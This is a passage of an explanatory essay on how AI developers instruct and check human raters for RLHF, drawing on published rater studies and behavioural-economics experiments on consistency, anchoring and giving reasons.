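Anthropic, by contrast, largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), raters chatted with a model and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as good as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. It chose its regular raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and did not filter them for agreement. When the researchers checked later, they agreed with raters only about 63% of the time.

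Anthropic still gave its raters plenty of guidance. In one worked example, a user asks what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost, and the model quotes an exact fare of $317. Anthropic called this a terrible response, because the model couldn't know the fare, and told raters never to reward such behaviour. The best reply said that the model had no current information and estimated a few hundred dollars. The researchers also kept in daily contact with a core group of raters on the chat service Slack, where they discussed difficult cases.

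Anthropic warned raters in writing to be very suspicious of web links, but the raters still often preferred replies with links that didn't work.

Bai and colleagues tried having raters review each other's conversations, but agreement was a poor measure of quality. Choosing between replies became harder as conversations grew more sophisticated, so raters who often took on difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. If Anthropic had kept only the high scorers, it would have lost some of its more ambitious raters and given the rest a reason to stick to easy subjects. The difficulty of these comparisons may also help explain the 63% figure, along with loose instructions.

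### One rule at a time

DeepMind had raters judge Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web, against 23 short rules, one at a time (Glaese et al., 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). One rule was "Do not make statements which are threatening". A rater saw a rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then recorded whether it had. Some rules covered things that raters might not otherwise have penalised, such as a chatbot claiming to have a body.

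In another task, raters answered questions about each of several replies before picking the best one. The questions included whether the reply was plausible and whether any evidence provided with it supported it. Answering these questions may have led raters to give factual support more weight in their choice.

Before starting, DeepMind's raters did five to ten practice tasks and saw the researchers' answers with explanations. DeepMind then used data only from raters who passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks. These raters agreed on the best of three replies 67% of the time, compared with about a third by chance. Narrow rules didn't guarantee agreement either. Agreement was moderate for a general rule against harmful statements and low for some subtler rules, such as the one against microaggressions.

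*Safe RLHF* (2023) compares asking raters separate questions about helpfulness and safety with asking for one overall preference. Raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but 61.7% on overall preference. They also agreed with the researchers more often when the questions were separate.

Part of the gain probably comes from giving raters less to decide. To give an overall verdict, raters have to weigh helpfulness against safety. When they answer separate questions about each, the developer does the weighing during training, so the data no longer includes raters' disagreements about the trade-off. DeepMind did something similar with a formula that added Sparrow's preference score to its average score on the rules.

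### What is public in 2025 and 2026

AI developers generally don't publish the instructions they give raters, though NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 guidelines are a recent exception. According to Lambert, a developer and a data company usually agree on long instructions covering priorities and unusual cases, then spend the first weeks of a typical six-week contract on calibration. Lambert's example of published instructions is still the InstructGPT document from 2022. Lambert also says that nobody outside the companies knows the exact balance of human and AI feedback used to train the latest models.

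D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, studied OpenAI's technical reports, product documentation and system cards (the reports that accompany new models) from 2017 onwards. They conclude that current disclosure is too limited for people with different values to evaluate the deployed systems properly. If they and Lambert are right, outsiders cannot tell what developers told the raters behind today's leading models, how developers checked the raters' work or how often the raters agreed.

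D'Alonzo and colleagues see RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. Developers collect, filter and combine people's judgements, as survey researchers do, but D'Alonzo and colleagues find RLHF weak by the standards of survey research on validity, on defining whose opinions the raters represent, and on combining and interpreting the answers. The results also determine what a system may produce, as in content moderation, and they object that these rules are buried deep in the system and hard to scrutinise.

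Surveys and moderation call for opposite instructions. Pollsters would spoil a poll on whether people have good government if they first defined good government for them, but a social media company would have no policy if its moderators each followed their own idea of decency. A developer that tells raters in advance what good behaviour means and presents the result as human preferences is describing a moderation scheme as a survey.

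### Applying a definition or reporting a view

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) had already drawn a similar distinction for data labelling in general. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply the developer's definition whether or not they agree with it, as a company needs them to when it enforces a content policy. In descriptive labelling, raters report their own views, which is what a researcher needs to study what people find hateful. Röttger and colleagues think either can be right, but that a developer should choose one, because otherwise the data will neither record people's different beliefs nor reflect one belief consistently.

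The choice also determines how to interpret disagreement between raters. In prescriptive labelling, disagreement suggests that a rater has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and the developer should fix the problem. In descriptive labelling, disagreement may be what the researcher wanted to find, and agreement can at best show how subjective the task is, not how good the data are.

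Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20, and all three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instruction | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

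The kappas are low in the first two groups because raters would have agreed about two-thirds of the time by chance. Telling raters to apply criteria made no clear difference when they had only a short definition, but giving them detailed guidelines did. Raters with the short definition seem to have relied on their own views, and they disagreed about much the same posts as the first group.

Because the raters were assigned at random and judged the same posts, this is good evidence that instructions can largely replace personal views. The third group's labels would suit a company that wanted to enforce those guidelines, but would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how often people find such posts hateful.

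InstructGPT's instructions were mostly prescriptive, but they ended by telling raters to use their best judgement on difficult trade-offs. Anthropic took a mostly descriptive approach, though it told raters in worked examples that certain replies were wrong.

### Three roles for a rater

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks why a rater's verdict should count and distinguishes three possible roles for raters. In the first, raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to decide. If the designers think a rater got a case wrong, they have no reason to defer to the rater. In the second, raters provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers, so designers who disagree with them have some reason to reconsider. In the third, raters have authority. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act on it even if they still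 think it mistaken, much as a legislature's vote does.

A single rater does not have this authority. Coyne suggests that a group could gain it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer had agreed to be bound by them.

| Role | Suitable raters | Sample question | Is agreement a good check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Yes, as is the designers' own answer key |
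| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Would most people find this offensive? | No |
| Authority | A random, representative group | As a representative, how would you weigh help against harm? | No |

Coyne places OpenAI's summary and InstructGPT projects in the first category. The InstructGPT researchers had described their project the same way: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Coyne places Anthropic's project and Sparrow under evidence, which seems right for Anthropic's project but doubtful for Sparrow. Whether a reply gives financial advice may be a question of fact, but DeepMind decided that the question mattered. It also taught raters with its own answers and excluded those who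 failed its checks, so the remaining raters were largely extending DeepMind's judgement.

Mixing roles can defeat a project's purpose. For example, if raters are supposed to reflect community standards, removing those who disagree with the designers makes them less representative. Coyne finds a minor case at Anthropic, where raters discussed hard cases with researchers on Slack, so their ratings partly reflected the researchers' judgement. A developer may also engage in "responsibility laundering" by crediting independent raters with decisions that it largely made itself.

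Coyne also argues that vague instructions leave raters unsure of their role. Raters told only to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless might apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of those words. All 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear. But they could still have understood the task differently from one another, so the survey only partly addresses Coyne's point.

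### The same instruction under different roles

An invented example illustrates how the role given to raters can change the preferences they report. A user asks for a wedding toast that teases the groom about his strict Catholic upbringing. One answer includes a mild joke about confession, and the other leaves religion out. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer the answer with the joke and 40 find the joke disrespectful. The developer then tells raters to match the majority's verdict on answers like these, and 95 choose the answer with the joke.

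If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, and company policy allows gentle religious humour on request, this is an improvement, because the 40 raters had misapplied the policy and the instruction corrected 35 of them. The instruction worked only because the majority happened to be right about the policy, so an answer key would have been safer.

If the raters are there to show what the public thinks, an instruction that turns a 60–40 split into a 95–5 split hides the disagreement they were meant to measure. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that change raises the score gap from about 0.4 to about 2.9. The reward model would then score a joke as if almost everyone welcomed it, even though two people in five dislike it.

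A question of fact, such as whether the joke describes confession correctly, falls somewhere in between. The majority view of reasonably well-informed people is good evidence if they judge separately, but much weaker evidence if they try to guess what the others will say. The developer should let them vote independently and count the votes afterwards.

If the raters have the authority to decide, the joke can fairly win by 60 votes to 40. But telling the minority to change sides takes away their vote and the reason for deferring to the group. Requiring each rater to judge jokes about different religions by the same standard would do less damage, because raters could still choose the standard.

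### When the principles conflict

Raters keep some discretion even when a developer wants them only to apply its principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl et al., 2025) defines this discretion as the latitude raters have in putting principles into practice, and distinguishes three situations. In consensus, the principles all favour the same answer and leave no room for discretion. In conflict, at least two principles favour different answers, as "follow the user's request" and "respect religious groups" might with the toast. In indifference, no principle favours either answer, as when the principles cover only truth and safety and a rater must choose between two harmless poems.

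Adding a principle may settle cases that the others left open, but it is also likely to create new conflicts. Making principles more specific, or removing controversial ones, reduces conflict but may leave more cases uncovered. InstructGPT's rule for weighing helpfulness against harm settled some conflicts in advance, but raters still had to decide what counted as "much more helpful" or "slightly less truthful".

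*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) reports that Buyl and colleagues found conflict or indifference in a larger share of alignment data than one might expect. Raters also disagreed in cases of supposed consensus. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* describes it as misreading or ignoring the text of the principles. More charitably, a rater who seems to defy a consensus may just have read one of the principles differently, since someone has to judge which answer each principle favours.

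When guidelines conflict, raters decide which takes priority, and the guidelines may not specify that order. If the developer also rewards raters for agreeing with each other, they will do best by settling such conflicts the same way. The reward model then learns whatever convention they adopt, even if nobody at the company chose it.

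## Telling people to be consistent

A developer who asks for consistent labels could mean any of four things. Suppose a rater prefers a short, plain condolence note written by a chatbot to a long, warm one. The developer may want the rater to choose the same note if the pair comes up again next week. It may want the rater's choices to follow a logical rule such as transitivity. Under that rule, a rater who prefers the short note to the long one, and the long one to a note in verse, should prefer the short note to the one in verse. It may want the rater to treat like cases alike, so that a rater who prefers short notes after a colleague's death also prefers them after a neighbour's. Or it may want the rater to agree with other people.

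Raters can meet any of these demands by thinking harder, as the developer presumably hopes, but they can also pass the same checks with less effort. They can remember an earlier answer and repeat it, or adopt a simple rule such as "shorter is better", which never produces a contradiction. They can also stick to middle scores. On NVIDIA's scale, raters who only ever called one answer slightly better could never differ by more than two points, so the developer would never discard one of their pairs for disagreement.

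### Matching your own earlier answers

Rewarding people for consistency can make it useless as a sign of quality. In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) gave students at the University of Bonn a minute to look at a text and then asked how many times the letter "e" appeared in it. The students did the same with a second text, knowing that both contained the same number of e's (there were 233). One group of 72 students earned money only for accuracy. Another 64 also competed for a €10 prize, which they won if other participants picked them for a further estimation task. Those participants knew only how far apart each student's two estimates were, and 75% picked the student with the smaller gap.

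The competition cut the average gap between a student's two estimates from 53.8 to 17.3 and raised the correlation between them from 0.37 to 0.94. Among students who didn't compete, those with smaller gaps were also more accurate. Part of that link is automatic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be right. Among students who competed, the gap no longer predicted accuracy. A student with no idea of the answer could hide that by giving nearly the same number twice.

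The second estimate also lost most of its value. Everyone was estimating the same number, so the correlation between their two estimates is a correlation between errors. If the errors are equally large and correlate at r, the average of the two estimates has (1 + r)/2 times the variance of one, which is 69% when r is 0.37 and 97% when r is 0.94. A developer who pays for two labels from each rater and rewards the rater when they match may therefore get little more information than one label would provide.

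Falk and Zimmermann explain such behaviour with a model in which some people know what they prefer, others are unsure, and everyone wants to look sure. An unsure person whose second impression contradicts the first will still repeat the first answer if

αβ ≥ 1 − 2l

α is the share of raters who are sure, β is the value of being thought sure relative to the value of answering correctly once, and l is the chance, given a rater's first and second impressions, that the first answer was right. Suppose half of all raters are sure (α = 0.5), and the others' impressions are right 60% of the time at first and 70% of the time on a second look. When the two impressions conflict, l is 0.39. An unsure rater will then repeat an answer that is probably wrong if β is at least 0.43, meaning that looking sure is worth at least 43% as much as being right. It could easily be worth that much to a rater who might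 lose the job by seeming unreliable.

People also stick to earlier answers when nobody asks them to. In a second experiment, 54 students estimated the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000. Twenty-eight of them wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded, and then learned that an earlier group's estimates had averaged 2,615. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing down until they had been told this average. The average was useful, because only five of the 28 first estimates were closer to the truth. Yet the final estimates of the students who had already written one down were, on average, 512 peas further from the truth than those of the other students.

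The groups were small, and writing down a number may simply have made students more confident in it. Either way, a rater who records a verdict and then discovers that the winning answer contains a false claim may be similarly reluctant to change it. Having raters check the facts before they give a verdict would be safer than inviting them to revise it afterwards.

Even a casual answer can influence later choices. Falk and Zimmermann asked 32 students, in the middle of a questionnaire, how much of €15 they would give to charity. The average answer was €4.27. When the students later received €15 and could donate some of it, they gave €5.38 on average, and about two-thirds gave exactly the amount they had named. Another 32 students who hadn't been asked the hypothetical question gave €7.63 on average. The first labels a rater gives on a project, while still learning the task, could similarly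 influence later ones.

These results make it harder to interpret checks on whether raters agree with themselves. For example, *Consistency is Key*, by Abercrombie and colleagues, uses the stability of raters' answers to diagnose problems with labels. If raters know that the developer counts how often their repeated answers match, that stability partly measures their wish to look reliable.

### Treating like cases alike

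A rater needs a first case to start from in order to treat like cases alike. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed in *Coherent Arbitrariness* how much can depend on that first case. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay for each product, knowing that they might have to buy one. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But more than 95% of all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

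The phrase in the title describes this combination of an arbitrary level and an orderly pattern around it. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single price. Suppose someone would pay between $5 and $30 for an average bottle of wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If they happen to agree to $25 for the average bottle, they have to value the rare one at more than $25 to be consistent. The second price is sensible given the first, even though the first could have been anywhere from $5 to $30.

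In another experiment, 90 MIT students heard a sample of an unpleasant noise and then named the payment they would want for listening to it. Half priced the noise in order of increasing length and half in order of decreasing length.

| Length of noise | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

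On average, both groups asked for more money for longer noises, so each group's answers looked reasonable on their own. But the first group asked for nearly twice as much as the second for the same 100 seconds of noise. The students seem to have picked a rough figure for whichever noise came first and adjusted from there.

The first answer can also influence later answers about different kinds of things. Ariely and colleagues played 44 students three different noises. For each noise, they asked whether the students would listen again for a suggested amount, and then how much they would want to be paid. The suggestions rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for some students and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for the others. The first suggestion affected the final prices more than the latest one did. Students who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents at the end, although they had just seen 10 cents,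 while those who had started at 10 cents and just seen 90 asked for 45.

Checking answers for consistency didn't remove the effect of an arbitrary starting price. In one experiment, 132 students named the payment they wanted for listening to a noise. A computer then asked whether they would accept five cents less or five cents more, and anyone whose replies didn't fit the price had to reconsider it. Students who had started with a suggestion of 50 cents still asked for an average of 60 cents, against 40 cents for those who had started with 10, and the gap did not close over nine rounds. An arbitrary price can pass this check as easily as any other. Everyone went through the check, so the experiment can't show what the check itself changed.

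An arbitrary starting point matters less for comparisons than for scores, because a rater who scores everything generously can produce the same preference labels as one who scores everything harshly. But it can still change the size of a preference. The business students in the bottom fifth by social security number valued the keyboard about $7 more than the trackball, while those in the top fifth valued it about $29 more. If a developer derived the strength of a preference from the gap between scores, as NVIDIA's guidelines do, the social security number would have affected the result. The effect would probably be smaller on a five-point scale with a description for each point, because scores can vary less.

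Being consistent can also mean applying a principle to a particular case. In *A Taste for Consistency and Survey Response Behavior* (2013), Falk and Zimmermann report three surveys in which an added question changed later answers. In one, they described a horrible murder to 95 students and asked whether they would approve of imprisoning the murderer for life, with no chance of release. Of the 48 students who answered only this question, 44 (92%) approved. The other 47 were first asked whether they agreed that everyone deserves a second chance, including dangerous criminals who have served their sentences. Just over half agreed, and only 32 of the 47 (68%) then approved of imprisoning the murderer for life.

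Falk and Zimmermann regard this as manipulation, and it is, in the sense that they could predict and produce the change. But the first question may have reminded some students of a principle they care about and would otherwise have overlooked. Similarly, a rater who agrees that chatbots should respect people's choices and then marks down a chatbot for lecturing about smoking could be judging the response better or only matching the earlier answer. If the order had been reversed and students had first condemned the murderer, fewer might have endorsed second chances, and they would have been just as consistent.

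When raters are told to be consistent across enough cases, the easiest way to comply is to apply one rule to the whole topic, even if the cases differ in ways that should affect the verdict. Some of the stricter raters in PluriHarms may have done this.

### Matching other people

Matching other people helps when their answers are good evidence about the question you are answering. The earlier group's average was good evidence about the peas because those students had estimated independently and the question had a correct answer. Other people's prices for a noise are much weaker evidence about how much it bothers you.

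Ariely and colleagues divided 53 students into eight groups. They first asked some groups whether they would listen to a noise for 10 cents, and other groups whether they would do so for a dollar. The students in each group then bid for the chance to earn money by listening to noises. The experimenter wrote everyone's bids on a board, and the three lowest bidders heard the noise and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid.

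Over nine rounds, bids drew closer together within seven of the eight groups, but not between the groups that had started with 10 cents and those that had started with a dollar. The 10-cent groups bid an average of 67 cents for a minute of noise, and the dollar groups bid $2.11. Low bids won the auction, which should have given people in the dollar groups a reason to undercut each other, but their average payment was still 59 cents per noise, compared with 8 cents in the 10-cent groups.

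A developer with only one of these groups would see agreement rise each round and might conclude that the group was learning what the noise was worth. The developer would need a second group with a different starting point to see the problem. Two labelling teams trained on different examples could diverge in the same way if members see their teammates' verdicts. Raters feel more pressure to follow their colleagues if the developer also dismisses those who rarely agree.

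Raters who are told to be consistent with each other, but can't see each other's scores, have to guess them. This favours features that are easy to put into words, because it is easier to predict that colleagues will notice a spelling mistake than that they will find a poem moving. It also favours middle scores. If a rater expects half their colleagues to answer 1 and half to answer 5, and loses pay in proportion to the squared distance from each colleague's score, their best answer is 3, even though nobody in the group thinks 3 is right.

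### Obeying a logical rule

A logical rule doesn't depend on anyone else's answers. Suppose a rater prefers the short condolence note to the long one, the long one to the verse, and the verse to the short one. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can match all three. If they are counted equally, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal, and the reward model gets no information about which note is best.

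The rater can repair the cycle by reversing any one verdict, but each repair produces a different winner. The short note comes first if it now beats the verse, the long note if it now beats the short one, and the verse if it now beats the long note. Someone who knew which verdict was a mistake could choose the right repair, and a rater who called two differences large and one slight has given a clue to which one it was. But there may be no mistake, since the short note may be more tactful than the long one, the long one more sincere than the verse, and the verse more memorable than the short one.

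Passing the test doesn't prove much either. A rater who tosses a coin for each of the three pairs will avoid a cycle 75% of the time, because only two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. A rater who always picks the shorter answer will always avoid a cycle, provided no two answers are the same length. Some task designs make cycles impossible to report. InstructGPT's raters, for example, ranked several answers at once, and a ranking can't contain a cycle whatever the rater thinks.

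Stricter tests ask for the strengths of preferences to fit together as well. The best known comes from the analytic hierarchy process, Thomas Saaty's method for turning paired comparisons into weights. A developer could use it to decide how much the criteria in a rubric should count. Suppose a rater judges accuracy (A) three times as important as clarity (B), clarity three times as important as tone (C), and accuracy three times as important as tone. In shorthand, A:B = 3, B:C = 3 and A:C = 3. The order makes sense, but three times three is nine, so A:C should be 9 if the other two ratios are exact. Saaty's consistency ratio measures the mismatch:

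CR = ((λmax − n)/(n − 1)) / RI

Here n is the number of items and λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the table of ratios. It equals n when the ratios fit together perfectly and exceeds n when they don't. RI is the average value of (λmax − n)/(n − 1) for tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three items. With three items there is a shortcut:

λmax = 1 + t^(1/3) + t^(−1/3), where t = A:C / (A:B × B:C)

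For this rater, t is 3/9, so λmax is 3.136 and the consistency ratio is 0.068/0.58, or about 0.12. The usual limit is 0.10, so the rater fails and has to change at least one answer.

| Answers | Consistency ratio | Weight of accuracy | Weight of clarity | Weight of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 (fails) | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Raise A:C to 4 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Lower A:B to 2 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
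| Lower B:C to 2 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Set all three to 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Any of the three small changes is enough to pass, and the ratio doesn't show which one matches the rater's view. The possible weights differ more when a rater tries for a perfect score. Raising A:C to 9 gives accuracy a weight of 0.69, while lowering A:B to 1 gives accuracy and clarity 0.43 each. The easiest way to get a perfect score is to call everything equally important, whether or not the rater believes it.

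The consistency test is useful for catching typing errors and reversed scales, such as entering 1/3 instead of 3. It becomes risky when software suggests the smallest change to the ratings that would pass, because a tired rater has a strong incentive to accept it.

### When people correct themselves

It matters who decides what to fix. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, make the best case that pointing out inconsistencies helps people correct real mistakes. They began by asking 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted their choices between bets to follow each of six standard rules, or axioms, of rational choice. These included transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A when only A and B are available. Participants who adopted a rule agreed to let the experimenters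 use it to make a choice for them, with real money at stake.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants reversed versions of the rules, to test whether people would adopt any rule they were shown. One reversed rule said that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must pick C over A. Participants adopted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

Participants then made 33 choices between bets, which the researchers had selected because people often break the rules on them. Those who had adopted a rule still broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

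Finally, participants saw each rule they had adopted next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone, and the wording didn't favour any of these. Of the 468 conflicts with standard rules, they resolved 47% by changing their choices to fit the rule and 13% by dropping the rule. They left 37% in place and did something else in the remaining 3%.

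This is much better evidence of mistakes than Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews, in which the experimenters pressed students to resolve their reversals. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had endorsed the rule in advance, could easily have dropped it, and stood to receive whatever they chose. If someone in that position changes a choice, it is natural to call the original a mistake by their own standards. The participants also didn't simply obey whatever rule was on the screen. When they resolved a conflict by changing either their choices or the rule, they changed their choices to fit a standard rule 79% of the time, but a reversed rule only 36% of the time.

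Still, 36% is a lot for rules designed to be unappealing. Some of the changes may also have settled choices participants had never really made up their minds about. One participant, who switched all the inconsistent choices to match the rule, wrote that they were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". Following the rule is a reasonable way to settle a close call, but it isn't quite the same as correcting an error.

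The result also depends on the rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data so that rules tested on more bets didn't count for more. Transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives were the only standard rules for which participants corrected their choices clearly more often than for the reversed rule. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people had trouble seeing how they had broken some of the more complicated rules. The transitivity result is encouraging for ranking chatbot answers, but it rests on only 41 conflicts.

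Online participants corrected themselves less often. Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to test the rule of independence, which says that if you prefer one bet to another, you should still prefer it when both have the same chance of being replaced by a third. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit the reverse of the rule just as often, so in this case they may have been mostly complying with the prompt.

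Bayle and colleagues had more success with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which they tested on 451 people from the same website. Participants corrected an average of 21% of their violations of the standard rule, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. This supports the original finding, but both rates were lower than in the laboratory, where they were 71% and 17%. About half the online participants had also adopted the reversed rule, which suggests that many weren't reading closely. Online raters who work through long queues of comparisons may well behave more like these participants than like students in a laboratory.

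Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, object that putting sensible rules beside absurd ones makes the sensible rules look better than they are. They removed the reversed rules and chose bets for which people might have a reason to break a standard rule. One pair looked like this:

| Chance | First bet pays | Second bet pays |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
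| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both bets offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first also offers a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% for the second. Under the standard rule, everyone should take the first bet. Yet someone who takes it has a 20% chance of winning nothing and seeing that the other bet would have paid €30. A person who would hate that might knowingly choose the second bet.

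Participants could later revisit all the choices relevant to a rule, including those that didn't break it. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and endorsed the rule, and as intentional if the person kept it and rejected the rule. Among the violations that clearly fitted either description, about 70% were intentional and 30% mistakes. The share of mistakes therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the experimenters make the reasons for breaking a rule as visible as the rule itself.

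Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, found evidence closer to Nielsen and Rehbeck's. They showed 596 Cornell students their inconsistent choices about hypothetical retirement investments and let them think again. On average, the revised choices fitted almost all the rules better. But greater consistency doesn't show whether the revisions were improvements, and researchers haven't agreed on another way to tell. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of identifying choices that people could improve: looking for specific misunderstandings, asking how confident people are, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is plainly wrong. The three methods picked out different choices.

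All these experiments used bets or investments, where the rules are precise and the payoffs are in money. Two condolence notes can differ in ways that nobody has listed, so a rater may have a good reason for an apparent inconsistency but be unable to name it. A developer who wants to use such prompts would be safest showing raters their conflicting verdicts without suggesting which one is wrong, letting them leave the conflict in place without penalty, and keeping the original labels. The developer could then compare the original and revised labels on pairs with planted errors. If raters caught no more of those errors in their revised labels than in their original ones, the prompts probably made them more consistent without making them more accurate.

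## Experiments on giving reasons before choosing

In several experiments, people who wrote down their reasons before choosing chose differently from people who didn't, and in one experiment they were less happy with their choice weeks later. Asking raters for reasons may therefore change their choices, even though it seems less intrusive than asking them to be consistent, since they can give any reason they like and nobody tells them which verdicts have to agree.

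### How reasons could change a preference

*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) uses a Monet painting to illustrate psychologist Timothy Wilson's explanation of how giving reasons can change preferences. Someone sees the painting and likes it. When she tries to explain why, she can't tell exactly what caused the feeling, so she looks for plausible reasons. She thinks of those that are easiest to put into words, perhaps that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject. She now gives these features more weight than she did in her first reaction and gives less weight to the features she can't name. She then gives the painting the lower rating that her reasons imply.

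Here is an invented example of when this would change a choice. Suppose a Monet poster scores 4 out of 10 on articulable features and 9 on tacit ones, while a poster of a cat scores 7 and 3. If articulable features normally carry 30% of the weight, the Monet scores higher overall, by 7.5 to 4.2. If writing reasons raises their weight to 70%, the cat scores higher, by 5.8 to 5.5. The order changes once articulable features carry more than two-thirds of the weight. But if the Monet scored higher on both kinds of feature, it would score higher overall whatever the weights.

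The idea that people can't see what caused their feelings goes back to a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Wilson. In its best-known study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and tended to choose the pair on the right. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned position. This was a rather unfair test of self-knowledge, because there was no difference in quality to find. The shoppers may also have worked along the row and kept the latest pair whenever it seemed no worse, without thinking about position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the study as proof that introspection is untrustworthy are wrong about what introspection should be able to report. Wilson's explanation can still hold if this criticism is right, because it requires only that the reasons that come to mind first are not always the ones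 that mattered most.

### Jams and college courses

The most famous test, Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), compared 49 college students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The five jams had ranked from first to nearly last among 45 brands in a *Consumer Reports* test. Seven trained tasters did the rating for that test, according to JoVE, a journal of filmed experiments. The students tasted the jams, and about half of them then wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. Everyone then rated the jams. The average correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who hadn't written about the jams and 0.11 for those who had.

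These correlations are less precise than they look, because each student rated only five jams. Someone who ranked five jams at random would have a 22.5% chance of a correlation of 0.5 or higher with the experts. Averaging over about two dozen students in each group removes much of this noise, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold for other jams, whose good and bad points might be easier to describe.

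The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks criticise the study in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from their book *Open Minded* in the MIT Press Reader. They point out that students' ratings matched their written reasons very closely. Students who thought the experimenter might compare the two could have made them match on purpose. If so, asking for reasons also put pressure on students to be consistent.

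The students had little cause to expect such a check. As Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe it, the experimenter told them that writing reasons was only a way to organise their thoughts, and then threw the sheets away. A second experimenter, who didn't know which students had written reasons, asked for the ratings, and the students put them anonymously into a covered box. They may still have wanted to be consistent, as Falk and Zimmermann's students did when estimating peas. But a wish to be consistent wouldn't explain why the written reasons pointed to a different ranking from the experts'.

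Newell and Shanks also note that most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them. By then they may have forgotten much of the taste and relied on whatever was easiest to recall and describe. In an early version of the experiment, five students wrote their reasons immediately after tasting each jam, and their ratings were closer to the experts', but such a small group is only weak evidence. The possible effect of memory matters for raters of text because they can usually reread both answers while they write.

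Wilson and colleagues admit that there is no harm in preferring a jam that experts dislike, as long as you go on enjoying it. But the students who gave no reasons agreed with the experts fairly well, so the experts' ranking probably partly reflected ordinary taste as well as professional standards. The low correlation with the experts among students who gave reasons is therefore some evidence that giving reasons moved them away from what they would normally have liked.

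In a second experiment, Wilson and Schooler had 243 students consider which college courses to take. They asked some to analyse their reasons for liking or disliking the courses, and others to rate how much each piece of information influenced them. They then compared the students' choices with evaluations that students had given the courses. These evaluations are a more persuasive standard than a panel of jam tasters, though a course that most people enjoy may still be wrong for a particular student. Both groups' choices matched the evaluations less well than those of students who did neither task. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009) point out in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* that rating every piece of information reduced the match more than analysing reasons did.

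Wilson and Schooler think the two tasks worsened people's judgments in different ways. Giving reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria. Considering every attribute makes each course look like a mixture of good and bad, so the courses seem more alike. A rater who considered every attribute of two chatbot answers might likewise call an excellent one only slightly better than the other.

### Posters and later regret

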